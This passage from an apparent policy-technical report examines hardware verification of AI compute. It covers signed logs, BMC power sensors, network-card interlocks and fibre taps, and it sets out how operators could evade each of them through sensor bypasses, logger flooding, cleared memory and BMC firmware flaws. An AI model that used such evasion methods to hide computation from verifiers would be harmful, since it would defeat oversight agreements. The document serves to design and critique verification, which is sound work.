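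- If someone replaces the device, an inspector should keep the old one for examination and record the new one's public key. Otherwise, an operator could destroy an inconvenient log by reporting a fault.

If the verifier allows too many gaps in the log for faults, the operator can use them to hide a lot of computing. For example, if the verifier ignored gaps of up to 1% of the time across 12,500 servers, the operator could gain the equivalent of 125 unmonitored servers, or 1,000 GPUs, running all month.

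### Committing now and revealing later

A detailed power trace or traffic log could expose commercial or military secrets, so the operator may not want to hand over all of it. The operator can instead keep the log and give the verifier a hash of it, known as a commitment. If the verifier later asks to see the log, the operator cannot substitute a different one, because the hashes would not match.

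Philippe and colleagues developed such a scheme for nuclear disarmament talks with North Korea. The state would commit at the outset to a full list of its sites, then reveal them one at a time as talks progressed. To make this possible, the scheme arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Applied to a data centre, it would work like this:

1. The device hashes each hour of readings separately.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains.
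3. It signs the root and sends it to the verifier.
4. When the verifier asks for a particular hour, the operator supplies that hour's readings and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root.

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the proof for one hour needs about ten hashes, or 320 bytes, and reveals no readings from any other hour. *Accountability of Things* notes that with a plain hash chain, proving that one record belongs to the log requires sending every hash leading to it. Keeping old roots and their record counts lets the verifier detect changes, deletions and insertions, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026).

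The hashes need one more protection because power readings are easy to guess. A reading in whole watts between 0 and 10,000 has only 10,001 possible values, and a computer could hash them all almost instantly to find the match. Philippe and colleagues prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing, which the state reveals only when it reveals the data. They also nest one commitment inside another, which would let a data centre disclose an hour's total energy first and the full trace only if the total raised suspicion.

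The verifier should choose which hours to inspect after the root is fixed. If 5% of the hours contain hidden work and the verifier picks 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one that contains hidden work is about 95%. The verifier must still be able to recognise the hidden work from the readings. The operator also has to keep the original data, because nobody can reconstruct a trace from its hash. The agreement would therefore need to treat "lost" data as a serious failure.

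The same approach works for records far more sensitive than power readings, such as the snapshots in Shavit's proposal. Petrie and Aarne would store only the snapshots' hashes in secure hardware and have the developer supply the matching snapshots in an audit, along with the code and data used to get from each one to the next. Petrie and Aarne also suggest opening logs only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or giving regulators access after a delay, when the secrets are worth less.

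### How much a device can afford to log

Whether the device can keep everything it records depends on what it measures. The table below compares four kinds of log for the earlier example of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers. The second row uses a rough estimate by Petrie and Aarne, and the third uses the sampling rate of Kimpson's probe.

| What the device logs | Data per second | Data per day | Whole site per day |
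|---|---|---|---|
| One server's power, as ten four-byte readings a second | 40 bytes | 3.5 MB | 43 GB |
| Short descriptions of the operations one chip runs | 10 KB | 864 MB | 86 TB |
| One GPU's supply current, at 199,808 two-byte samples a second | 400 KB | 34.5 GB | 3.5 PB |
| All traffic on one 400 Gb/s network card, at full rate in one direction | 50 GB | 4.3 PB | 432 EB |

A cheap memory card could hold years of the power log in the first row. Ten readings a second are enough to show a cycle that repeats once a second. The network card would produce over a billion times as much data as the power log, far more than its device could keep.

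The device could keep only hashes of the traffic. A hash for every second would take up 2.8 megabytes a day. But a hash can only confirm a copy of the traffic that someone else provides. To provide that copy, the operator would have to store 4.3 petabytes a day for each card or reproduce the traffic exactly by running the job again.

Random sampling lets the verifier examine some of the traffic itself. Keeping one packet in a million reduces the log to about 4.3 gigabytes a day. Sending a 140-gigabyte gradient in 4-kilobyte packets would take 35 million packets, so the sample would include about 35 of them each time the chips exchanged it. The sample could easily miss a brief, small transfer. The device must also keep its choice of packets secret until they have passed, or the operator could send revealing packets when the device isn't sampling.

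A logger that cannot keep up gives an operator another way to hide activity. Zhao and colleagues tested earlier secure loggers for ordinary computers under heavy load and found that they lost between 31% and 98% of their records, while the system Zhao's team built lost almost none. Any device could easily log ten power readings a second, but an operator might deliberately flood a network card with packets so that it dropped records of hidden traffic. Counting every packet, including those with no record, would at least show how many had gone unrecorded.

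### An honest log of a false reading

All of these protections apply after the sensor has produced a reading, so they don't detect tampering with the measurement itself. If a server is drawing 8 kilowatts and the operator has fitted a copper bypass that carries half the current around the sensor, the sensor reports 4 kilowatts. The device gives this reading the correct time and counter, adds it to the chain and signs it with a genuine key. Attestation also succeeds, because the firmware is the approved version. The verifier therefore receives a log that passes all these checks but shows half the power the server is drawing.

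The operator could get the same result by changing the sensor's calibration or sending false signals along the wire between the sensor and the device. Petrie and Aarne consider this a drawback of using the server-management module, which contains the baseboard management controller in some newer servers. The module is not on the main path for the chips' data, so an attacker may find it easier to fake what it reads. A network card is on that path, but only for traffic that leaves the server. Ansari thinks the counters inside AI chips are no safer, because chipmakers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

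Readings can also be wrong without any tampering. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5% for power readings on some older chips, but no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the processor used in the A100. Without that figure, the verifier can't tell how large a discrepancy should count as suspicious.

A correct reading can still mislead a verifier who compares it with the wrong baseline. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 recorded stretches of permitted work that set his monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor then raised fewer alarms on permitted work, and in one test where training ran alongside inference, it missed all the training. Signing those recordings would have protected them from later changes but left the training in the set.

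### Cross-checks, vetted parts and enclosures

One defence is to measure the same activity in several ways. Petrie and Aarne argue that an attacker would then have to falsify every source consistently. In the example above, four servers might report 4, 8, 8 and 8 kilowatts while a separate rack meter shows 32. The 4-kilowatt gap between the servers' total and the meter reading would expose the bypass.

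This comparison works only if the sources are independent and accurate enough. An operator that controls the rack meter can alter its readings to match false server readings. If the server readings may be off by 5%, the operator could lower all four by that amount and hide 1.6 kilowatts in the rack, roughly the power of one or two GPUs. Across the 3,125 racks in the example, that would be about 5 megawatts. Comparing power with network traffic is an even weaker check, because a chip can run at high load while sending almost nothing out of the server.

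The verifier could also run a known job and check that the readings respond as expected. Kimpson tried a similar check on his monitor, using openly run training. It exposed one faulty set-up, which flagged only 0.17% of the training, but not the set-up with the 18 added stretches, which still flagged more than 99% of openly run training while missing hidden training. Likewise, a sensor could pass every announced test if the operator switched on the false signal only afterwards.

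A second reply is to use parts that both sides have examined. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the designs of monitoring processors and comparing them with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also describe running the same calculations on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. These measures make a hidden flaw in the processor less likely, but three sound processors that receive the same false sensor signal will agree on the wrong answer, so the sensor and its wiring have to be vetted too. Baker and colleagues still list checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design as an open research problem. States that help design the parts could also introduce weaknesses too subtle for reviewers to find.

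Sealing the sensor, wiring, clock and signing device inside a case addresses the bypass more directly, because opening the case would leave visible damage or erase the key. Ansari argues that the case should be required to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, since no case can be completely tamper-proof. That standard suits a verifier that needs to detect cheating on thousands of servers and can tolerate a few successful attacks.

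Petrie and Aarne found that a few sealed security modules on the market hold the top rating under a widely used American standard, and that the current models have no publicly known breaks. They still expect a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, and they can't estimate the cost per device. AI hardware is harder to seal than these modules. A single chip can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must pass through the case, and technicians need to replace failed parts. Baker and colleagues say engineers have yet to develop tamper-proof server enclosures.

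If the case surrounds only the sensor and the signing device, the operator can attach a bypass to the power cable outside the case without touching the seal. If it surrounds the whole server, with the sensor where the power cable enters, the operator would have to break through the case to bring in a second supply.

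## Baseboard management controllers as sensors

Sealing a new sensor into every server would take years of engineering, whereas every AI server already contains a baseboard management controller (BMC). However, the operator administers the BMC and can normally update its firmware. The BMC's value to a verifier depends on how good its readings are and how much control over it the operator would give up.

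### What a BMC can read without the main processor

Supermicro, a large server maker, uses a BMC with two Arm processor cores in its recent servers. Supermicro lists fans, power supplies, memory, CPUs, GPUs and network cards among the parts the BMC monitors.

A BMC could help check that chips stay switched off, because it keeps running when the main processors do not. If a monitoring program on the main processor stops reporting, the server could be off or someone could have stopped the program. A BMC can keep recording that the fans have stopped and the power draw is close to zero. But if someone unplugs the server, the BMC stops reporting too.

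The BMC collects its readings over small management links, separate from those carrying the server's work. Arm, the processor designer, describes a prototype that uses two standards for this. The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) carries messages over several kinds of wiring. The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) sets a common format for temperatures, voltages, currents, fan targets and power states, so a BMC can read parts from different manufacturers.

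Administrators usually get the readings through either the older Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) or the newer Redfish. In Redfish, each sensor has its own web address and returns its reading as structured text. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the company's power-management software uses Redfish to collect power readings from its AI servers, from the DGX H100 to the GB300. The software can also set power limits for whole servers and individual GPUs through the same interface.

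A "BMC reading" can come from any of several sources, some easier to trust than others. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) notes that the server power figure usually comes from a sensor in the power supply. GPU readings come from the GPU itself. In 2025, NVIDIA contributed code to OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for BMCs, that fetches power and energy readings from its GB200 chips. In one test, a GPU reported a total of 269,948 joules, which a chip drawing a kilowatt would use in four and a half minutes. Securing the BMC would protect GPU readings only after the GPU had supplied them.

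### How often and how accurately

Many BMCs report the power draw at a single instant, and *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) notes that such readings cannot account for the energy used between them. Energy estimates based on these readings can be badly wrong even when the sensor is accurate. Dell documented an accuracy of 1% for its IPMI power readings, but the POWER9 study cites research that found severe aliasing in them (false patterns caused by sampling a changing signal too slowly).

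Training is especially prone to this because its power draw repeats. Suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts for 0.8 seconds while it computes, then 4 kilowatts for 0.2 seconds while it exchanges gradients. Its average draw is 7.2 kilowatts, but a BMC that takes a reading exactly once a second will report either 8 kilowatts every time or 4 kilowatts every time, depending on when it started. If it takes a reading every 1.01 seconds, the log will show a 101-second cycle instead of the real one-second cycle.

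An energy counter fixes part of the problem. It keeps a running total, so the BMC can subtract one reading from the next to get the energy used in between, however far apart the readings are. In the example, a counter read once a minute would give the correct average of 7.2 kilowatts, but it would not show the one-second cycle. A verifier needs at least two readings a second to see that cycle.

Supercomputer makers have built much faster BMC systems. Bull, now part of Atos, developed High Definition Energy Efficiency Monitoring (HDEEM) and sells it in its production machines. HDEEM adds magnetic current sensors to a server's power lines and connects them to the BMC through a programmable chip. *HPC HW POWER MONITORING*, a guide to measuring power in supercomputers, gives these figures:

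- HDEEM records the power of a whole blade (a slim server that slots into a shared frame) 1,000 times a second.
- It records the power going to the processors and memory 100 times a second.
- Its stated uncertainty is plus or minus 2%.
- By comparison, NVIDIA GPUs typically update their own power reading about ten times a second, with an error of 5–10%.

HDEEM shows that a BMC can sample fast enough to follow a training cycle in detail. But it needs extra sensors and electronics on the board, so a firmware update would not give an ordinary AI server the same performance.

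Two percent of an 8-kilowatt server's draw is 160 watts, much less than one busy GPU draws. Across the 12,500 servers in the earlier example, independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total error of roughly 18 kilowatts. If every sensor read 2% low, the total would be wrong by 2 megawatts, enough to power about 2,000 GPUs. Averaging more readings doesn't remove a shared bias, so the verifier would need to check the calibration of a sample of servers against an instrument it trusts.

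Ordinary faults also complicate the record. An NVIDIA troubleshooting guide for DGX B300 servers describes power readings that freeze at one value until someone resets the BMC. A secure log would record and sign the frozen value every second. A verifier might mistake the repeated values for an operator replaying old data, and resetting the BMC would interrupt the log.

HDEEM also shows that an accurate sensor is not necessarily a trustworthy one. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) reports that HDEEM stores its samples in its own memory, which holds the last seven hours. A verifier that collected the data once a day would lose 17 hours out of every 24. HDEEM also has commands to start recording, stop recording and clear the memory. These help researchers measure how much energy a program uses, but an operator could also use them to hide activity from a verifier.

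### The security record

BMCs have a poor security record, partly because they have so much power over the server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers examined a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) that is common in data centres. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. They also gained access to the server's operating system from the BMC. AMI's software runs on many manufacturers' servers, and NVIDIA worked with AMI on the fixes.

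Attackers have also exploited AMI's firmware in practice. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the United States cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The flaw lets an outsider take full control of a server without a password, then replace firmware, permanently damage the hardware or leave the server restarting endlessly. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates its severity at 10.0, the highest possible score. Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue.

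In April 2026, Cisco fixed ten flaws in its management controller, nine of them in the web interface that administrators use, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026). NCSC Ireland warned in *Cisco Integrated Management Controller Authentication Bypass Critical Vulnerability* (2026) that the worst, which had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, could give an outsider administrator access. Neither organisation knew of any attacks using it at the time.

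In August, HD Moore, a founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that intruders could previously enter about 12% of the BMCs on companies' internal networks without cracking a password, and that the new findings raised this to roughly a third. Some of the devices controlled a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware. runZero's list of affected products includes equipment from Raritan, which makes power distribution units for racks, so a rack meter that the operator already owns may have similar problems.

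SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers* describes a flaw in the 2004 version of IPMI that still makes more than 24,000 servers on the public internet leak information about their passwords. About a third of these servers have default or easily guessed passwords.

### Why severity scores can mislead a verifier

Most of these flaws matter because they give an outsider the powers of an administrator. The operator is already the administrator and can log in, change the settings and reset the device. Even a flaw that scores 10.0 may therefore add little to what a cheating operator can do. But it could let a hostile third party falsify an honest operator's log, or let a dishonest operator blame someone else.

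A verifier should worry most about flaws that let an administrator install firmware the manufacturer never approved. Supermicro's BMCs have had several. The security company Binarly (2026) found a way to bypass a fix from early 2025 to the firmware signature check. Supermicro issued new fixes, and Binarly bypassed those too, which led to further patches in January 2026. According to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*, the flaws disclosed in September 2025 allow complete and permanent compromise of the system.

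Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists more than 100 board models affected by the latest pair of signature flaws and gives each flaw a severity score of 7.2. The score is lower than Cisco's or AMI's partly because an attacker needs administrator privileges to exploit the flaws. That requirement is a real obstacle to ordinary attackers, but an operator trying to deceive a verifier already has those privileges.

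In June 2026, Supermicro published another *Vulnerability Disclosure*, about a flaw that could let someone, again with administrator privileges, permanently compromise the controller. Staff at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, found the flaw and reported it so that Supermicro could fix it. Their discovery shows that a data-centre operator can have the skills to find such flaws. Supermicro knew of no malicious use in either case.

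Today's BMCs may already be useful against a weaker opponent, such as a cloud customer. A customer that rents a virtual machine has no access to the BMC, so an honest cloud company could use the BMC's readings to check on the customer. The readings are less reliable if the customer rents a whole physical server. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker could implant malicious BMC firmware on such a server, and that the firmware would remain when the next customer took over. A cloud company would have to check the firmware between customers before relying on the readings.

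### What would have to change

An operator needs the BMC to run its data centre. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists functions for the DGX B300 that include managing user accounts, changing the BMC's settings, resetting it, switching the server on and off, and capping its power. A verifier could not take all of these away from the operator. It would have to separate logging from the rest of the BMC, so that an administrator could restart a server but not alter the record of the restart.

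BMC manufacturers already sign their firmware, but the Supermicro case shows that signature checks can fail repeatedly. A separate chip, preferably from another supplier, could serve as the root of trust. It would check the BMC's firmware before the BMC starts, attest to the firmware version and hold the key that signs the log. An operator that found a flaw in the BMC would still have to defeat the separate chip.

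The parties would also have to agree on how to approve updates. If the verifier takes a month to review each one, every server will run for that long with flaws that attackers may already know about. If the operator can install urgent updates without approval, it can change the logging code in an update it labels urgent. One compromise is to let the operator update the management functions freely but keep the logging code and its signing key on hardware that those updates cannot access.

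*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends that meters of computing activity ideally be read inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields a program and its data from other software. The same approach would suit a BMC's logging program. Nine of Cisco's ten flaws were in the web interface, which a logging program does not need. If the program ran separately, an intruder in the web interface would not automatically gain control of the log. The separate program would also be small, which would make it easier for both sides to review.

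The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard lets a BMC check the identity and firmware of other components before it accepts their data. Arm includes SPDM in its manageability requirements for servers, and some recent HPE, Dell and Cisco servers use it. SPDM could stop an operator from substituting a fake device for a GPU. It would help less with a simple current sensor, which has no processor or key to prove its identity and would still need physical protection.

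The readings must be kept in storage that the operator cannot clear. At HDEEM's full rate of 1,000 readings a second, with four bytes per reading, a server would produce about 346 megabytes a day, or 10 gigabytes a month. A small memory chip could hold that, so the harder requirement is to remove the command that clears the chip.

A BMC needs a way to report to the verifier, but BMCs normally send their data over a management network that the operator runs. Connecting them directly to an outside party would conflict with standard security advice. NVIDIA, for example, tells operators to isolate BMC networks and never connect them to the internet. A direct connection may not be necessary, because if the BMC signs each message, the operator can pass it to the verifier but can't change it without detection. Blocked messages would count against the operator like any other gap in the log. One-way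 hardware, which lets data out of the building but not in, could provide an independent route without giving outsiders access to the servers.

These changes would make the BMC less convenient for the operator and would require server manufacturers to cooperate. An external probe avoids both problems, and Kimpson emphasises that the verifier can measure supply current without the operator's cooperation. The BMC's advantage is that it provides a wider range of readings, which can be checked against each other. If a server's power sensor shows 4 kilowatts while its fan speeds and temperatures are consistent with 8, something is wrong with the sensor or its wiring. This check is useful only if the firmware is sound, because compromised firmware could falsify all the readings so that they match.

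### Open firmware and replaceable modules

States that distrust each other would find it hard to rely on a BMC with closed firmware made by a company in one of them. With open firmware, both sides could read the code, compile it themselves and compare the hash of the result with the one the BMC attests to. Network World reports that one open firmware, OpenBMC, already runs on Supermicro's newest generation of servers and NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, and that Intel and Google use it.

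Open-source code can still contain serious errors. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's implementation of IPMI that allow attackers to bypass its login checks. Because many companies share the code, a single flaw can affect many products. These flaws strengthen the case for verifiers to review a small logging program thoroughly and keep it separate from the much larger body of management code.

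Another open-source project, Caliptra, is a root-of-trust design that chip companies can build into their processors. It could help establish which chip and firmware produced a reading, but not whether the reading was accurate.

Replacing the BMC may be easier than securing the existing one. The Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-centre hardware designs, has developed a plug-in card called the Data Center Secure Control Module. *AI Based Cybersecurity for Next Generation Data Center Servers*, a blog post by Axiado, which sells security chips for servers, says the card takes over most management functions from the main board. The owner can then upgrade these functions without replacing tens of thousands of motherboards. Some newer servers already have such modules.

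To answer the objection that operators control their BMCs, the parties to an agreement could jointly design a management module, have both sides inspect samples, and install it in every compatible server. Inspectors could remove a few modules at random and take them apart, which they could hardly do with a server's main board.

The vetted module would still read the old sensors on the server's board, so the slow sampling, calibration errors and risk of tampering would remain. The server would also need new current sensors to match HDEEM. Servers without a socket for the module could not use it, and manufacturers implement Redfish differently enough that the module would need adapting to each design.

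The operator would also have to trust the module. A BMC can switch off a server, change its firmware and, as NVIDIA's researchers showed, provide access to its operating system. A state would be reluctant to install a device with those powers in all its servers if a rival had helped design it. The parties could reduce this risk by allowing the jointly designed part only to read sensors and sign the log, and leaving power control and firmware updates to a separate controller that the operator chooses.

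## Network cards as sensors

A network card carries the data that servers exchange during a job, and the job will fail if the wrong data pass between them. A baseboard management controller only reports on a server's work, so an operator can feed it a false power reading without affecting the job. The card's position on the data path is one reason why Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising component for an outside developer to modify.

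### The traffic of a training run

Training across many servers produces far more network traffic than inference, because the chips exchange gradients in every cycle.

The figures in this example come from arithmetic, not measurement. The 70-billion-weight model from earlier has a 140-gigabyte gradient in 16-bit format. The operator trains many copies of the model on different data. Each copy is split over the eight GPUs in one server, and each GPU has its own network card. Each GPU therefore holds 17.5 gigabytes of the gradient and must combine it with the matching part from every other server. A common way to do this is a ring exchange:

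1. The GPUs that hold the same part of the gradient form a ring. Each divides its 17.5 gigabytes into as many pieces as there are GPUs in the ring.
2. In the first pass, each GPU repeatedly sends a piece to the next GPU, which adds its own numbers. By the end, each GPU holds the finished total for one piece.
3. In the second pass, the finished pieces travel round the ring until every GPU has all of them.

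In each pass, a GPU sends all but one piece's worth of data. With N copies of the model, the total is:

data sent per GPU = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × 17.5 GB

Each GPU sends 17.5 gigabytes per step with two copies of the model, 31.5 with ten, 34.7 with a hundred, and about 35 with many more. A 400 Gb/s card carries 50 gigabytes a second, so sending 35 gigabytes takes at least 0.7 seconds.

Developers try to run this exchange while the chips are still computing. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta did this for Llama 3 and DeepSeek for V3. This overlap can reduce the dip in power that a power meter would be used to detect, but it does not reduce the amount of data passing through the card.

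Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates, from speeds published by DeepSeek, that a group of 256 GPUs serving a large language model would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. With the usual packaging, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the group would send users 96 megabytes a second, or about 0.4 megabytes per GPU. At that rate, a GPU would take about 26 hours to send users the 35 gigabytes that it would send in a single training step.

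Training and inference differ less in their traffic inside the data centre. DeepSeek spreads one copy of its model over 4 servers to process prompts and 18 to generate answers, so the servers must exchange intermediate results. The servers that process a prompt also send the others the key-value (KV) cache, a set of stored calculations that the model needs to continue the text. Loading a model from storage moves all its weights at once. A large transfer by itself is therefore weak evidence of training, but evidence is stronger if a transfer of the same size occurs among the same GPUs in every cycle.

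It is uncertain how reliably a verifier could use such patterns. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to use the data that chips exchange to show that a cluster ran only its declared work. Petrie and Aarne say researchers still need to collect examples of permitted and forbidden workloads, develop classifiers and try to fool those classifiers.

### Training that mostly bypasses the card

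The example assumes that each server's internal links connect only eight GPUs. NVIDIA's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in a rack, enough for nine copies of the model. The GPUs could combine the nine copies' gradients over the internal links, then share the work of exchanging the result with other racks. This would cut the traffic through each network card to a ninth.

| Where the copies run | Data sent through each card per step | Time at 400 Gb/s |
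|---|---|---|
| Many eight-GPU servers, one copy in each | 35 GB | 0.7 s |
| Many 72-GPU racks, nine copies in each | 3.9 GB | 0.08 s |
| A single 72-GPU rack | None | None |

The last row describes the most serious gap, which is growing as manufacturers connect more chips internally. Cankaya notes that one of Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 AI chips, enough to complete a leading training run without using the network between pods. Cankaya also expects that a single planned NVIDIA rack, the NVL576, could train a model that would have counted as leading in early 2026.

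An operator can also exchange gradients less often. If the GPUs in the first row processed data for ten minutes before each exchange, they would send an average of 58 megabytes a second, about 0.1% of the card's capacity. The operator could hide this more easily among other traffic, but training could become less effective.

### Counters, samples and hashes

The smallest modification would be to make the card sign a record of how much data it sends and receives. Network cards already count packets and bytes, so the main additions would be secure timestamps and the log protections described earlier. Ten readings a second would be enough to show a 0.7-second exchange and would reveal nothing about its contents.

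Traffic counts are most useful when the declared work should produce little traffic. There is no obvious reason for a server supposedly running a small model on its own to send 35 gigabytes a second to its neighbours. But an operator could declare work that needs a lot of communication, or send meaningless data between servers so that they all appear equally busy. Even accurate counts would not show whether the data was gradients or random numbers.

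The next level is to record samples of the data. Even a small sample can be informative, because a piece of a gradient depends on the model's weights and the data it was training on. Cankaya argues that these long lists of numbers are effectively unique. A verifier could rerun the declared training step and check whether it produces the same values. Baker and colleagues suggest using logged values this way to make it harder for an operator to invent a training history afterwards.

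The verifier needs to know which part of the computation each sample came from for the comparison to be practical. Cankaya proposes labelling each transfer with its job, the type of data, the layer of the model and the training step. The operator could supply these labels without the verifier having to trust them, because a false label would cause a mismatch when the verifier re-executed the work. The labels would add very little traffic compared with the data they describe.

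Recording hashes instead of samples would reveal less, but it makes re-execution harder. AI chips can round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so a re-execution that is accurate enough for any practical purpose could still produce a completely different hash. Cankaya suggests that the device could store the sampled numbers themselves, or that the operator could record enough about its software and operating conditions to reproduce every bit. The second option is more speculative, in Cankaya's view.

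Designers must also decide which parts of each packet the device should hash. Packet headers contain delivery information such as addresses and sequence numbers. Operators do not normally keep these headers, so a hash that includes them may be impossible to reproduce later. Hashing only the contents avoids this problem, but an operator could then hide messages in the unchecked headers.

### When the traffic is encrypted

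If a GPU encrypts data before passing it to the network card, the card can record the data's amount, timing and destination but not its contents. Cankaya replies that most leading AI systems do not encrypt the traffic between their chips. Where they do, the operator usually has the keys and, once the session is over, could give them to the facility that checks the samples.

This does not work if a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor, creates temporary keys and never reveals them, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can decrypt the traffic afterwards. NVIDIA is moving towards this kind of protection across its processors and internal links. An agreement might have to either include the monitoring device in the encryption process or require unencrypted traffic on monitored links, which would remove a safeguard for cloud customers.

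### The interlock design

Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious proposal puts a trusted "guarantee processor" in the network card so that the card can control traffic as well as record it. They call a component in this position an interlock. The chip and the card would sit in the same secure enclosure, and all data and instructions entering the chip would pass through the card. The verifier would then need to know much less about how the chip works.

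The card would first establish which chips can work together:

1. The operator declares which devices need to communicate.
2. Each card looks up the public keys of the approved devices, or asks an outside authority for permission and receives the keys with the approval.
3. Each card creates a temporary key for the data it sends and shares it only with the approved devices.
4. The cards encrypt outgoing data and decrypt incoming data with these keys.

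A chip outside the declared group could not read the data, so an agreement could limit a training run to a certain number of chips. But an operator might train a model in stages and declare each stage as a separate job. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the cards also keep a running count of the operations that could have contributed to each result.

Each card would store a separate count for every chip whose work had influenced its data, and attach the list to everything it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If the cards kept only a single total, chip A's card would add its own 2,000 to the incoming 3,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for A and B would give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

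An operator could try to restart the count of operations by saving a partly trained model and later bringing it in as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the cards could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had approved the data or had seen its hash long before. For example, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and at least 30 months.

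This method still requires an accurate count of the operations on each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's own performance counters, its code or its power draw. If these counts are wrong, the interlock can produce a wrong total even when it precisely tracks how results move between chips.

In a stronger check, the operator would declare each operation as it happens, and the card would read small parts of the chip's memory and repeat some of the calculations. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify the memory readings, which pass through several other components. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also blocked such readings by other companies' devices.

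### The hardware and the time it would take

Many network cards already have general-purpose processors and encryption hardware, and the fastest ones handle 800 Gb/s. Petrie and Aarne list several further requirements for a card that could act as an interlock:

- The guarantee processor should have about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it can check the work of one of the chip's 192 processing blocks.
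- The card needs direct access to the chip's memory and a buffer that holds passing data long enough for the processor to examine some of it.
- It must encrypt 800 or preferably 1,600 gigabits a second, and store months of logs.
- It needs the secure start-up, key storage and defences against physical attack that any trusted logger would need.

Encryption on this scale seems to need little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting data takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can send 128 gigabytes a second towards the wider network, and encrypting all of it would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting its internal links as well would take about 3%.

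A card that cannot encrypt all its traffic could authenticate a random selection of packets. It would attach real signatures to those packets and meaningless ones to the rest, and only the receiving card could distinguish the two. If the cards checked one packet in a hundred, an attacker who altered 500 packets would have about a 99% chance of being caught, but one who altered a single packet would have only a 1% chance. The traffic would also no longer be confidential.

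The enclosure is a harder problem because the GPUs in an eight-GPU server also exchange data over internal links, so the network card is not the only route into each chip. The interlock would have to surround all the GPUs linked this way, which might mean a whole rack. It would also have to cover the storage connections and the separate network that links the servers to the internet.

The parties would also have to trust whoever made the card. Updating an existing card's firmware would be quicker, but it would require the manufacturer's help, and outsiders would struggle to inspect a proprietary chip. Some of NVIDIA's BlueField cards also run OpenBMC, the firmware with the critical flaws disclosed in September 2026. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an open design for the guarantee processor, with updates that take effect only if enough parties sign them. The operator would still be installing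 a device that could read its chips' memory and cut off their communication.

The interlock is a proposal, and Petrie and Aarne do not report building or simulating one. The FlexHEG prototype they mention measures power instead. The closest system in service is Amazon's Nitro, in which a separate card handles security tasks and isolates cloud customers from one another. Nitro shows that a network card can enforce security rules at scale, but not that an outside verifier could rely on the cards to check Amazon, because Amazon controls them.

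In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate, and that otherwise the system would have to wait for a new generation of AI chips. They describe a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for the separate projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They also expect that companies with large data centres would find it costly to replace their existing network management and encryption systems.

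### Separate taps on the cables

A verifier can place a network tap on the cable instead of modifying the card. On optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter that sends a small share of the light to the verifier's equipment. The splitter contains no software, does not delay the traffic and cannot change it. Unlike an interlock, the tap has no access to the chip's memory.

Cankaya considers three places for taps and estimates the cost of each:

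- Taps where traffic enters and leaves the data centre would record prompts, answers and commands. The equipment would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre.
- Taps on the storage network would show when servers load models, read training data or save a partly trained model. Hashing all this traffic would cost about 0.3–0.5%.
- Taps on the links between groups of servers would capture gradients. Sampling these links would cost about 0.2%, rising to as much as 1.5% for links closer to the chips.

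These figures cover the equipment but not the physical security around it. The links between groups of servers carry too much data to record in full. Cankaya's example group of 256 GPUs has 256 outside links, which together carry about 205 terabits a second. The proposed solution is to put a splitter on every link and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. The operator would not know which link the verifier was recording.

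Suppose hidden training used 8 of the 256 links continuously, and the switch moved to a new random link every second. The chance of recording at least one of the eight within two minutes would be about 98%. The verifier would still have to show that this sample of hidden work did not come from any declared job.

The splitters weaken the signal on the operator's own link. Cankaya judges that diverting 10% of the light would measurably increase failures across a large network. Diverting 5% would be safer but would give the verifier a weaker signal. One common type of short-distance fibre has too little signal to spare, and replacing the equipment at each end to use another type could cost about 1% as much as the data centre itself.

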